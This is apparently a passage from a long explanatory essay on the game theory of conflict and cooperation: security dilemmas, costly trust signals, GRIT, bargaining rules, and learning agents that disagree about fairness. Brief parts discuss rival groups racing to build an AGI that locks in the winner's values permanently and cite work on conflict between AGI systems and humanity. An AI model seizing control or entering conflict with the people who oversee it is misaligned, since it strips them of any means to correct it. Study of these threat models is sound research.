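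Greater suspicion requires more respect, or respect on both sides. Suppose B thinks A's estimate lies between 0 and 0.6. If A has a weight of 0.2, B's probability that A will wait rises from 1/6 to 4/9. That is still too low if B is an egoist, but it is enough if B also has a weight of 0.2, because B's threshold is then 1/3.

Judged by A's original objective, respecting B helps only by making B more likely to wait. If B's chance of waiting stays at 40 per cent, A gets 1.2 on average by waiting and 1.4 by striking. Respect therefore leaves A better off only if it raises B's chance of waiting to about 47 per cent or more. Both agents may still strike, because an agent that gives its rival's objective any weight below 1 does best to strike if it is certain the rival will.

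Making the rival less vulnerable has a similar effect. If being struck left an agent with 0.5 instead of 0, an egoist would wait at a probability of 1/3, as an agent with a weight of 0.2 would in the original game. Jervis recalls that some American defence analysts argued around 1960 that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better against attack. The United States would lose some of its power to coerce, but a Soviet Union that could survive a first strike would have less reason to launch one.

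All this depends on peace being better than a successful strike. If striking a waiting rival yields 4 instead of 2, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, where concern for an egoistic rival fails as it did before. An agent with a weight above 1/3 always waits and the egoist always strikes, so the agent gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by striking back.

In Jervis's historical example, the British thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, and they tried to satisfy them. That policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security. In *Reply*, Collins (1999) restricts the term "security dilemma" to powers that accept the existing order, so by his definition Britain and Nazi Germany were not in one.

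### Proving peaceful intentions

A state usually cannot tell which of these two games its rival is playing. During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev assured Kennedy that the Soviet leaders knew they could not successfully attack the United States, so the Americans had no reason to strike first. But a leader planning an attack could say the same thing. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) explains how actions can be more convincing than words. Trustworthy agents can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy agents are.

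Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a version of Kydd's model with benign and hostile agents. Both types get 0 from mutual defection and −1 from cooperating with a defector. A benign agent gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperator, and a hostile agent's payoffs for these two outcomes are reversed. The agents play twice. A factor k multiplies all first-round payoffs, so a small k means that round has low stakes. Each agent knows its own type and thinks the other is benign with probability t, which Kydd calls trust.

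Suppose benign agents cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not, so that cooperating marks an agent as benign. A hostile agent could pretend. Cooperating in the first round costs it k whatever the other does, and it gains 2 in the second round if the other is benign and falls for the trick. Pretending therefore does not pay if k is greater than 2t. A benign agent that cooperates gains k in the first round if the other is benign and loses k if the other is hostile, and it gains 2 in the second round if the other is benign. Cooperating is worth the risk if k(1 − 2t) is less than 2t. When t is below one half, cooperation is thus a reliable signal if

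2t < k < 2t / (1 − 2t).

However low trust is, some stakes satisfy this condition. At a trust level of 1/3, k can be between 2/3 and 2. At 1/10, it has to be between 0.2 and 0.25, so reassurance is possible but requires very precise judgement.

Respect can change an agent's type. If a hostile agent facing a benign one gave the other's payoff a weight between 1/3 and 1, it would rank the outcomes as a benign agent does. It would then be willing to take the first-round risk it previously avoided, and the benign agent would see from this that something had changed.

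Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. A computer paired the participants at random, made each one benign or hostile, and told them the chance that their partner was benign, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. First-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times the second-round stakes. As the model predicts, low first-round stakes made cooperation common but uninformative. Benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest, but at the highest stakes many benign players were no longer willing to risk cooperating. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

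Benign pairs still cooperated much less than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, it predicts that every benign pair will cooperate in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 per cent, and even at high trust it peaked at 54 per cent. At low trust, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even when the stakes favoured cooperation.

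Much of this caution cost the players money. With a trust of 2/3 and first-round stakes of 0.6, a benign player could expect $0.91 from cooperating in the first round and $0.65 from defecting. Benign players who defected when they should have cooperated guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for those who cooperated. Students playing for a dollar are in a very different position from governments facing war, and Yoder and Haynes allow that policymakers may be more rational. But the result suggests that an agent hoping to calm a rival should expect a weaker response than the expected payoffs imply, especially where there is little trust to begin with.

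### Small steps

During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for building trust called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side takes a small conciliatory step without waiting for an agreement. If the other makes a comparable gesture, the first side takes a larger step, and the process continues. If the other does nothing, the first side can reverse its step without much loss of security, as the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* explains.

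President Kennedy tried this in 1963. He halted nuclear tests, the Soviet Union did the same, and the two governments then signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. They also matched each other's cuts in military budgets, front-line troops in Central Europe and the production of nuclear material for weapons. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example". According to the website Russia Matters, the two governments consulted informally before announcing each step but did not negotiate the details or verify that the other had complied.

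Sarah Bidgood, a researcher on nuclear non-proliferation, credits GRIT with advancing arms control under Kennedy and again under George H. W. Bush. She also notes the scholar Wheeler's objection that the method does not guarantee that a partner who answers small steps will remain trustworthy when the stakes and the temptation are higher. In Kydd's model, this problem arises when the first-round stakes are too low, because a hostile agent can return small favours while it waits for an opportunity worth taking.

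Concessions can also backfire by teaching the other side that pressure works. Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions in the late 1980s had this effect, although they reduced the danger of war. In December 1988 he announced cuts in Soviet troop levels, and in talks on conventional forces he accepted core Western proposals. Collins regards this as a GRIT-type strategy, perhaps an unconscious one, but finds that the Reagan administration pocketed the concessions and credited them to its own toughness. In the 1990s many Russians felt that the West had betrayed them, which helped politicians who wanted to delay ratifying the START II arms treaty.

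We can't tell from either case how much GRIT itself achieved. Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the year before, so they had other reasons to look for agreement. In *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), Jason Ralph accepts that GRIT helped to end the military confrontation, but points out that the Cold War was about more than the military balance.

### Compromise instead of a race

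Some rivals not only fear each other but also have conflicting goals, because each wants to remake the world in a way the other would hate. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that even these rivals usually do better by making a deal than by racing for complete control. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if that means eliminating most habitats. The two groups are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values permanently. Each group values victory at 100 and defeat at 0 and has an even chance of winning, so the expected value of the race is 50 for each.

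The welfarists could propose to eliminate 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on, and to keep some of every species. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60 per cent as good as victory. Each side could then have 60 per cent of the value of victory for certain, instead of a gamble worth 50 per cent. This is respect by agreement, and each side can justify it entirely by its own original objective.

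The gain depends on the shape of the two sides' utilities. Tomasik illustrates the best available deals with the curve

y = 100 − x²/100,

where x is the welfarists' utility and y the ecologists'. The fully even deal on this curve gives each side about 62. The curve bulges outwards because each side can begin by giving up what matters little to it and a lot to the other. Between one agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples, and that both value every extra ton of metal equally, there may be no such bulge. An even split is then worth 50 to each, the same as the race. If the value of a share rises with its square, half of everything is worth only 25, and both agents prefer to race. Tomasik thinks that agents of this kind are rare, but he offers this only as an opinion.

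The example leaves out what racing destroys, and including that loss strengthens the case for a deal. If racing destroys a fifth of the value of winning, each side can expect only 40 from it, and the paperclip and staple makers now gain by splitting the metal. Agents whose value rises with the square of their share would still rather race than split. But they would do better by tossing a coin for everything, which would give each an even chance of the full 100.

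A deal also requires the two sides to hold compatible views of their chances. If each believes it has a 65 per cent chance of winning a costless race, each will demand a deal worth at least 65. On Tomasik's curve, a deal worth 65 to one side is worth less than 60 to the other, so they race. Some people refuse to put a price on what they hold sacred. Tomasik notes that offering them money can make them less willing to compromise, although they may accept a deal if the other side makes a concession on something it holds sacred.

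Enforcement is the weakest point. Tomasik himself likens the race to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and says deals need robust mechanisms to maintain them, which may be missing once one faction has control. Suppose a side that stands down while the other secretly keeps racing has only a one in ten chance of winning, so it can expect 10 and the cheat can expect 90. Before standing down, a side would have to be at least 80 per cent sure that the other will keep a deal worth 60, and even a side that was certain could do better by cheating.

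If both sides give the other's utility, on Tomasik's scale, a weight between 0.6 and 1, each prefers keeping the deal to cheating a partner that keeps it, which the agreement alone does not ensure. The fear of being cheated remains, as in the pre-emption game. The sides can reduce that fear by dividing the race into stages because, as Jervis points out, a betrayal does little harm when each transaction is small. But cheating in the last stage, which gives someone control, cannot be punished in a later one.

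### Which causes of conflict respect removes

When rational agents fight, there is usually some outcome that all of them would have preferred. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton builds on work by the political scientist James Fearon and attributes such conflicts to private information, the inability to make binding commitments and miscoordination. Agents may also have preferences that make conflict itself attractive.

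Private information leads to conflict when an agent wrongly bets that its rival is weak. Suppose A can offer to split a prize of 100 evenly or demand 80. A weak rival would accept 20, while a strong one would fight, leaving each side with 30. An egoistic A demands 80 if it thinks the chance that its rival is weak is above 40 per cent. If A values the rival's payoff half as much as its own, it demands 80 only if that chance is above two thirds. Respect therefore makes war less likely, but it may leave A worse off. If the chance is 50 per cent, a respectful A offers the even split and gets 50, whereas demanding 80 would have brought it 55 on average. Disclosing the rival's strength would remove the risk for both sides, but an agent may be unable to prove how strong it is, or may fear that the proof would expose its weaknesses.

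Giving weight to another agent's payoff can reassure that agent when a binding promise is impossible. In one of Clifton's examples, a country attacks a rival that will soon be much stronger, because the rival cannot commit to using its future strength with restraint. If the rival gives the country's payoff enough weight, it will want to show restraint anyway. The country must still believe that this weight is real and will last, and Jervis warns that leaders cannot bind their successors. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that commitment problems and information failures are both especially likely between people and artificial general intelligence, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the balance of power could shift suddenly.

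Respect leaves most of the risk of miscoordination in place. Agents may commit to accepting only certain settlements before they know what the others have committed to, and these commitments may be incompatible. A respectful agent will probably accept a wider range of settlements, which makes a clash less likely. But two respectful agents can still end up fighting if each insists on a different settlement that it sincerely considers fair to both.

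An agent loses its preference for conflict if it comes to respect the other agent instead, but respecting a spiteful rival does not make that rival less spiteful. In the pre-emption game, an agent whose weight on the other's payoff is below −1/3 strikes even if it is certain that the other will wait. Clifton notes that milder spite is also harmful because it leaves fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, which makes all the other causes of conflict more dangerous.

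## How the terms of a compromise are set, and what happens when agents disagree about fairness

Agents that would rather settle than fight still have to choose a settlement, and they usually prefer different ones. Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists could both do better under many divisions of the world's wild habitats than by racing, but some divisions favor one group and some the other. Baumann points out that in situations richer than the Prisoner's Dilemma, where everyone can tell which move is cooperative, one agent's fair compromise can look like exploitation to another, even when both know all the payoffs.

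### Four rules for dividing a gain

A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs (u₁, u₂) that the agents could reach by agreement, including through lotteries between outcomes. The disagreement point (d₁, d₂) is the pair of payoffs they get if they reach no agreement. An agent with a good fallback can hold out for more, and it may also try to worsen the other's fallback with threats. A bargaining solution is a rule for selecting one outcome, given the feasible set and the disagreement point.

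| Rule | Outcome it picks |
|---|---|
| **Nash** | the one that maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | the Pareto-optimal one where (u₁ − d₁)/(b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(b₂ − d₂) |
| **Egalitarian** | the one that maximises the smaller of u₁ − d₁ and u₂ − d₂ |
| **Utilitarian** | the one that maximises u₁ + u₂ |

Here b₁ is the most that agent 1 could get from any agreement that leaves agent 2 no worse off than under its fallback, and b₂ is the same for agent 2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule therefore gives both agents the same fraction of their greatest possible gain.

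*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares some of these rules on a simple split. Two agents divide one unit of something and get nothing if they fail to agree. Agent 1 takes a share x and has a utility of x. Agent 2 takes the rest and has a utility of √(1 − x), so it gains much more from the first part of its share than from the last. Agent 2 is therefore risk-averse, and values a guaranteed quarter of the unit as highly as a 50% chance of the whole.

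Nash's rule maximises x√(1 − x). The slope of this product is zero when 2(1 − x) = x, so x = 2/3. Each agent's best possible payoff is 1, from getting the whole unit, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule equalises their utilities. Setting x = √(1 − x) gives x² + x − 1 = 0, so x ≈ 0.618. The egalitarian rule gives the same answer here because the best payoffs are equal. The utilitarian rule maximises x + √(1 − x), whose slope is zero when √(1 − x) = 1/2, so x = 3/4.

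| Rule | Agent 1's share | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| **Nash** | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian** | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

The risk-averse agent gets the smaller share under every rule, but how much smaller depends on the rule. Economists defend each rule by the general properties, or axioms, it satisfies.

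| Property | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pareto-optimal** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Impartial between the agents** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Unaffected by the units of utility** | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Unaffected by removing unchosen options** | yes | no | yes | yes |
| **Nobody loses when there is more to share** | no | partly | yes | no |

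Nash's rule is the only one with the first four properties. Doubling all of agent 2's utility numbers illustrates the third property, since it doesn't change agent 2's preferences. The split doesn't change under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, but the utilitarian rule now gives agent 2 the whole unit, and the egalitarian rule cuts agent 2's share from 0.382 to 0.172. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules need a common scale for the agents' utilities, as does the weight α.

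The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on options that nobody takes. If the agents rule out every split that gives agent 1 more than 0.8, agent 1's share falls from 0.618 to 0.542, although the old split is still available. Under the Nash rule, agent 1's share stays at 2/3.

Nash's rule is odd in a different way, because adding an option can make an agent worse off. Suppose two agents with fallbacks of 0 can reach (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) or any lottery among them. The rule picks (0.75, 0.75). If the agents then discover an option worth (1, 0.7), the rule picks that one, so agent 2's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7 even though all the earlier options are still available. Kalai–Smorodinsky would give both agents about 0.77. It protects an agent from such losses only if the new options do not raise the other agent's best possible payoff, which is why the table has "partly".

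The utilitarian rule also ignores what each agent could get without an agreement. If agent 1 could get 0.8 that way, the rule would still give it 0.75, so it would refuse. The Nash bargaining solution would give it 0.933. Baumann notes that, for this reason, economists do not usually count the utilitarian rule as a bargaining solution.

One reason for an agent that cares only about its original objective to follow any of these rules comes from a bargaining model. Two agents take turns proposing how to split one unit, and each rejection multiplies the unit's value to both by δ, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the proposer can keep a share σ. An agent that rejects an offer becomes the proposer one round later, which is worth δσ to it now. The proposer must therefore offer δσ and keeps 1 − δσ, so σ = 1/(1 + δ). The proposer keeps two thirds at δ = 0.5 and 0.5025 at δ = 0.99. As the agents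 become more patient, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, so two egoists can get close to it without concern for fairness. But the result depends on the procedure and on each agent knowing how patient the other is.

### Merging two objectives into one

Agents can agree on a joint objective and maximise it, instead of choosing outcomes case by case. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if the joint objective ranks one option at least as high as another whenever every agent does, it must be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities (λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ for two agents). The theorem does not determine the weights.

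The agents have to use the same weights. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) proves this for agents whose contributions to one another's utility add up. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's goals. Alice gains 1 for every unit anyone spends on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so s units from either person bring him √(2s). If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 3.16.

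Suppose Alice and Bob now each give the other's utility a weight of one third. Alice spends 0.06 units on Bob's goals, Bob spends half a unit on Alice's, and they get 10.44 and 3.33. Both gain. But if Alice weights Bob's utility at 5/3 of her own and Bob weights hers at 3/5 of his, they maximise the same sum. Each then spends 1.39 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's. Bob still gets 3.33, but Alice gets 12.22. Two agents with moderate respect for each other can therefore miss most of the possible gains, because each still favours itself and they maximise different sums.

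One way to set the weights is to rescale everyone's utilities to have the same spread and then add them up. Treutlein argues against this because it can leave some agents worse off than with no compromise, and prefers to pick the outcome with a bargaining solution and derive the weights from it. In the split of one unit, the Nash bargaining solution gives agent 1 a share of 2/3, which maximises a sum in which agent 2's utility counts 1.15 times as much as agent 1's. If agent 1's fallback rises to 0.5, its share rises to 0.833 and agent 2's relative weight drops to 0.82.

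The weights change with the circumstances, so agents that apply Nash's rule separately to each problem are not maximising any single merged objective. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) finds that any bargaining rule that treats the parties symmetrically from the outset is inconsistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern postulates, the conditions for consistent choice that underlie expected utility. Two agents may therefore have to choose between bargaining evenly each time and acting together as one consistent agent.

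### When the parties expect different things

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties, such as two nations, that build one machine to act for both. If they hold the same beliefs, the machine can maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem suggests. If their beliefs differ, both can expect to do better with weights that change over time.

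In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each would then expect a value of 27, compared with 20 from halving the cake.

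No fixed weights produce this behaviour. A robot that gives Alice more than two thirds of the total weight always gives her the cake, one that gives her less than a third always gives it to Bob, and one in between always halves it. The robot has to multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that the party assigned to what the robot has since observed. If the weights start out equal and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and Alice gets the cake. Critch proves that every Pareto-optimal policy must shift its weights in this way and use each party's own beliefs to judge what is good for that party.

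In Tomasik's race, differing beliefs made a deal harder because each side overrated its chance of winning without one. Alice and Bob disagree instead about what will happen after they make a deal, so they can bet on it.

But Alice and Bob gain only in their own expectations. Whatever the cake's colour, their utilities add up to 30, whereas halving it would have given them a total of 40. The loser gets nothing and will want to back out. If Alice won three such bets in a row, the weights would shift from 1:1 to 729:1 in her favour, and Bob would have little reason to leave the machine running. The policy therefore needs a commitment that holds after one side has lost.

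Critch also assumes that the two know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from each other. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice has not, she should revise her beliefs before betting against him. The theorem does not ensure that both do better than their fallbacks, because serving one party alone also counts as Pareto-optimal. Critch also leaves open the problem that a party may gain by exaggerating how good its fallback is or misreporting its beliefs.

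### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

The choice of rule may make little difference to the total. In the split of one unit, the two utilities add up to 1.25 under the utilitarian rule and 1.24 under the others. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) describes a system that proposes settlements and steers them towards normative constraints. With this steering, joint welfare on three collections of negotiations was between 1 and 3 per cent lower than under Nash's solution, but two agents can lose far more when they follow different rules.

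Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested how learning agents fare when they disagree about fairness. They had in mind companies that each train a system to negotiate for them and release it without first agreeing with the others on what is fair. They use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where agents are willing to cooperate but follow different principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes.

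Their simplest example is a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together but disagree about which one. If they go to different concerts, both get nothing.

| | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose Bach** | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **Both choose Stravinsky** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Different concerts** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Fair coin decides, on average** | 2.5, 2.5 | 3, 1.5 |

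In the symmetric version, every impartial rule selects a coin toss that both players can see. In the asymmetric version, the utilitarian rule selects Bach, with a total of 5 against 4. The egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, where the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. A fair coin maximises the Nash product, at 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, while either concert alone gives 4. All three rules are defensible, but impartiality still excludes some outcomes. If the payoffs from the two concerts were (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule would select the second.

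*Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) shows that in symmetric games, an agent that cannot observe payoffs can still copy its opponent in a way that makes their average payoffs nearly equal, whatever the opponent does. The opponent cannot exploit the agent, but an opponent that plays badly will lower the agent's payoff too. But symmetry does not guarantee that learning agents will find an even-handed solution. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two agents had to pass each other without colliding. One learned to go straight ahead and the other to step aside, though nothing in the layout favoured either agent. Two agents that had both learned to go straight would crash if they met.

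Stastny and colleagues used four games. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, each have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid picking up coins. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Together they do best if each takes only coins of its own colour.

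The other two games, a repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky and a new version of the Coin Game, are asymmetric bargaining problems. In the new Coin Game, a Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin appear at the same time. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and one of them gains more from it. Only the player of the matching colour can take the Disagreement coin. Always collecting the Cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff. Under a rule that also counts equality, the player who gains less from the Cooperation coin can occasionally take a Disagreement coin without being punished.

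The agents learned by one of two methods. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, each learner accounts for how changing its own behaviour will alter what the other learns next, but the method has no explicit standard of fairness. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat trains one policy to cooperate and another to punish, and switches to the second when it detects that the other player is defecting. The cooperative policy maximises a welfare function that the designer chooses. For some agents this was the utilitarian function, V₁ + V₂, where V is a player's expected total reward, and for others it was an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty for any gap between the two players' recent rewards.

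The researchers tested the agents with partners they had trained with (self-play) and with partners that had trained separately (cross-play). They scored each pair by whichever welfare function gave it the highest score, with 0 for complete failure to cooperate and 1 for the optimum. A low score therefore can't come from judging agents by a standard that neither of them held.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, the agents generally kept cooperating in cross-play, where separately trained agents are paired. In the bargaining games, their scores fell slightly when both had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. In the new Coin Game, tit-for-tat agents in cross-play scored 0.82 when both were utilitarian, 0.95 when both were inequity-averse, and 0.12 when one was utilitarian and the other inequity-averse.

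When those two agents swapped roles, they scored 0.92. The roles probably matter because in one arrangement each agent's rule favours itself, so one takes Disagreement coins and the other punishes it. In the other arrangement, each agent's rule favours its partner, so neither does anything the other would punish. In Bach or Stravinsky, by contrast, two players who each defer to the other's taste end up at different concerts, just as they do when each insists on their own.

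LOLA agents failed even though no one had given them a fairness rule. In the repeated Bach or Stravinsky, some training runs settled on one concert and some on the other, and agents from different runs failed to coordinate. In the new Coin Game, nearly all LOLA agents learned something close to the egalitarian outcome, so sorting them by the rule they seemed to follow made little difference. The researchers tuned the training for good results in self-play and discarded some failed runs, so the drop in cross-play looks somewhat cleaner than it would be in practice.

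*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) helps to explain how a learning method can contain a hidden standard of fairness. It studies agents that experiment more when their utility is low. If all the agents respond to utility in the same way, they eventually settle on the equilibrium with the highest minimum utility, as an egalitarian would want. If one agent is consistently harder to satisfy, they settle on the equilibrium it likes best, because it would disrupt any other.

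Agents can also fail to coordinate when they agree about what is best. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) shows that different attitudes to risk are enough to split a population between two conventions, even if everyone has the same payoffs and prefers the same convention.

Separate training does not always cause trouble, however. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that five independently trained versions of a driving agent did about as well with one another as with their own training partners. The agents probably have less to bargain over in traffic than they would with a pair of unequal coins.

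### Flexible agents and how to exploit them

The tit-for-tat agents had no way of responding to a partner with different principles, and sometimes mistook the difference for cheating. Stastny and colleagues therefore built norm-adaptive agents, which accept a set of welfare functions instead of one. Such an agent starts with one function from its set and picks again if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only if no function in its set explains what the partner is doing.

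These agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.69 if the inequity-averse agent also accepted the utilitarian function, and to 0.91 if instead the utilitarian agent also accepted the inequity-averse one. Rosenschein and Genesereth's agents similarly reached deals through the overlap between their lists of acceptable outcomes.

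But a flexible agent ends up following the rule of any partner that accepts only one, so choosing how flexible to be is itself a game. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, player 1 does better under the utilitarian rule and player 2 under the egalitarian one. If two flexible players settle on each rule half the time, and we ignore the few rounds they lose before finding a match, their average payoffs are as follows.

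| | Player 2 accepts both rules | Player 2 accepts only the egalitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts both rules** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 accepts only the utilitarian rule** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken, in which each player wants to be rigid if the other is flexible and flexible if the other is rigid. If neither can tell what the other will do, in one equilibrium each is rigid a third of the time. They then clash in one meeting out of nine, and get 2.67 and 1.33 on average. Being open to several ideas of fairness thus serves an agent's original objective only if the agent does not meet too many partners that take advantage of this openness.

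Stastny and colleagues show that no policy design can avoid this trade-off entirely. Suppose player 2 has an egalitarian policy that is in equilibrium with an egalitarian partner, who gets 2. A utilitarian player 1 cannot get more than 2 against that policy, because otherwise the egalitarian partner could gain by switching to the utilitarian's policy, and the pair would not be in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 cannot get more than 1 against a utilitarian policy that is in equilibrium with a utilitarian partner, who gets 1. When the utilitarian and the egalitarian meet, they therefore get at most (2, 1), two thirds of what the coin would give them. To do better, at least one of them must use a policy that others could exploit.

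All these agents knew each other's rewards exactly, which real negotiators rarely do. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) relaxes this assumption with a mediator that knows only the direction in which each agent would most like to move the current proposal. The method doesn't require a common scale of utility, but both sides must accept the mediator, so they need some agreement about procedure before they can resolve their disagreement about the outcome.

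### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Agents that disagree about fairness can make partial concessions instead of either insisting on their own standard or accepting the other's. Baumann argues that they should still try to cooperate to some extent when their standards differ, and should keep punishments proportionate. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, suggests how to do this without inviting exploitation.

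In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a responder part of $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if it refuses, both get nothing. A responder that accepts anything will get offers of $1 from any proposer that can predict this. A responder that refuses everything below $5 is safe from exploitation but gets nothing from a proposer who sincerely believes that $4 is fair. Yudkowsky's responder accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer q with probability

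p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

Without the exponent, the proposer would expect exactly $5 from every offer below $5. The exponent makes each less generous offer slightly worse for the proposer. The last column of the table shows how often people accepted such offers in one experiment Yudkowsky cites.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Acceptance by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
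| **$5** | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% |
| **$4** | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% |
| **$3** | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% |
| **$2** | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% |
| **$1** | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% |

A proposer that cares only about money does best to offer $5, but one that sincerely believes $4 is fair still reaches a deal about five times out of six. A proposer can use the same method against a responder that refuses anything below $9. It offers $9 no more than 55 per cent of the time, so the responder expects less than the $5 it could have had by accepting an even split. Disagreement about fairness loses money for both sides, since an offer of $4 leaves them with a combined average of $8.32 out of a possible $10. Yudkowsky accepts this loss because the researcher Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining method can always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome and also give agents no reason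 to lie about their utilities.

The policy works only if proposers can predict it, because once an offer of $4 has been made, accepting it always brings more money than refusing. Yudkowsky has in mind agents that can examine each other's decision procedures. He says that nobody has derived the policy from more basic principles of rational choice.

The policy also depends on who else is in the population. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 0.7, but some "doves" accept it with probability 0.9. A proposer who offers $3 then expects $4.90 from an ordinary responder and $6.30 from a dove. If more than one responder in fourteen is a dove, a proposer that can't tell them apart does better by offering everyone $3. With the probabilities in the table, about one dove in eighty would be enough. Agents in a population with many doves therefore have to refuse low offers more often than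 the formula requires, and Yudkowsky suggests that this may be why people do.

People's standards of fairness also vary between groups. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30 per cent, while another group was more willing to accept low offers. Artificial negotiators differ too. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most offers in a trading game, while agents programmed to maximise their gains often refused.

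Yudkowsky first set out the idea without using chance, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Two agents play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which they get (12, 12) if both always cooperate and (8, 8) if both always defect. The first agent thinks that (12, 12) is fair, and the second thinks that (11, 13) is. If the first agent accepted (11, 13), it would reward others for claiming such views. It can safely accept (10, 11), because the second agent then gets less than the 12 it would get from (12, 12). The second agent can accept this too, because the first gets less than the 11 it would get from (11, 13).

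Armstrong replied with a rule that gives each agent what the other considers fair for it. Here the result is (11, 12), which is better for both. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a utilitarian and an egalitarian would get (2, 1), exactly the limit that Stastny and colleagues later derived. One commenter objected that under Armstrong's rule an agent loses nothing by holding a view of fairness that is harsher on its partner, so even a little spite would lead it to hold one. Under Yudkowsky's version, an agent loses slightly by holding such a view, but the outcome is slightly worse for both agents.

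*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) reaches the same point in a different way. It studies agents that act through computer programs that can read each other's code. If the agents' demands clash, the programs can renegotiate from the failed outcome to one that both agents prefer. Each agent can secure at least what it would get from its least favourite Pareto-optimal outcome, which in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky is again 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Further rounds of renegotiation may add very little, because an agent that expects its partner to keep conceding does best by offering only a tiny improvement each time.

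## What respect does to threats and extortion

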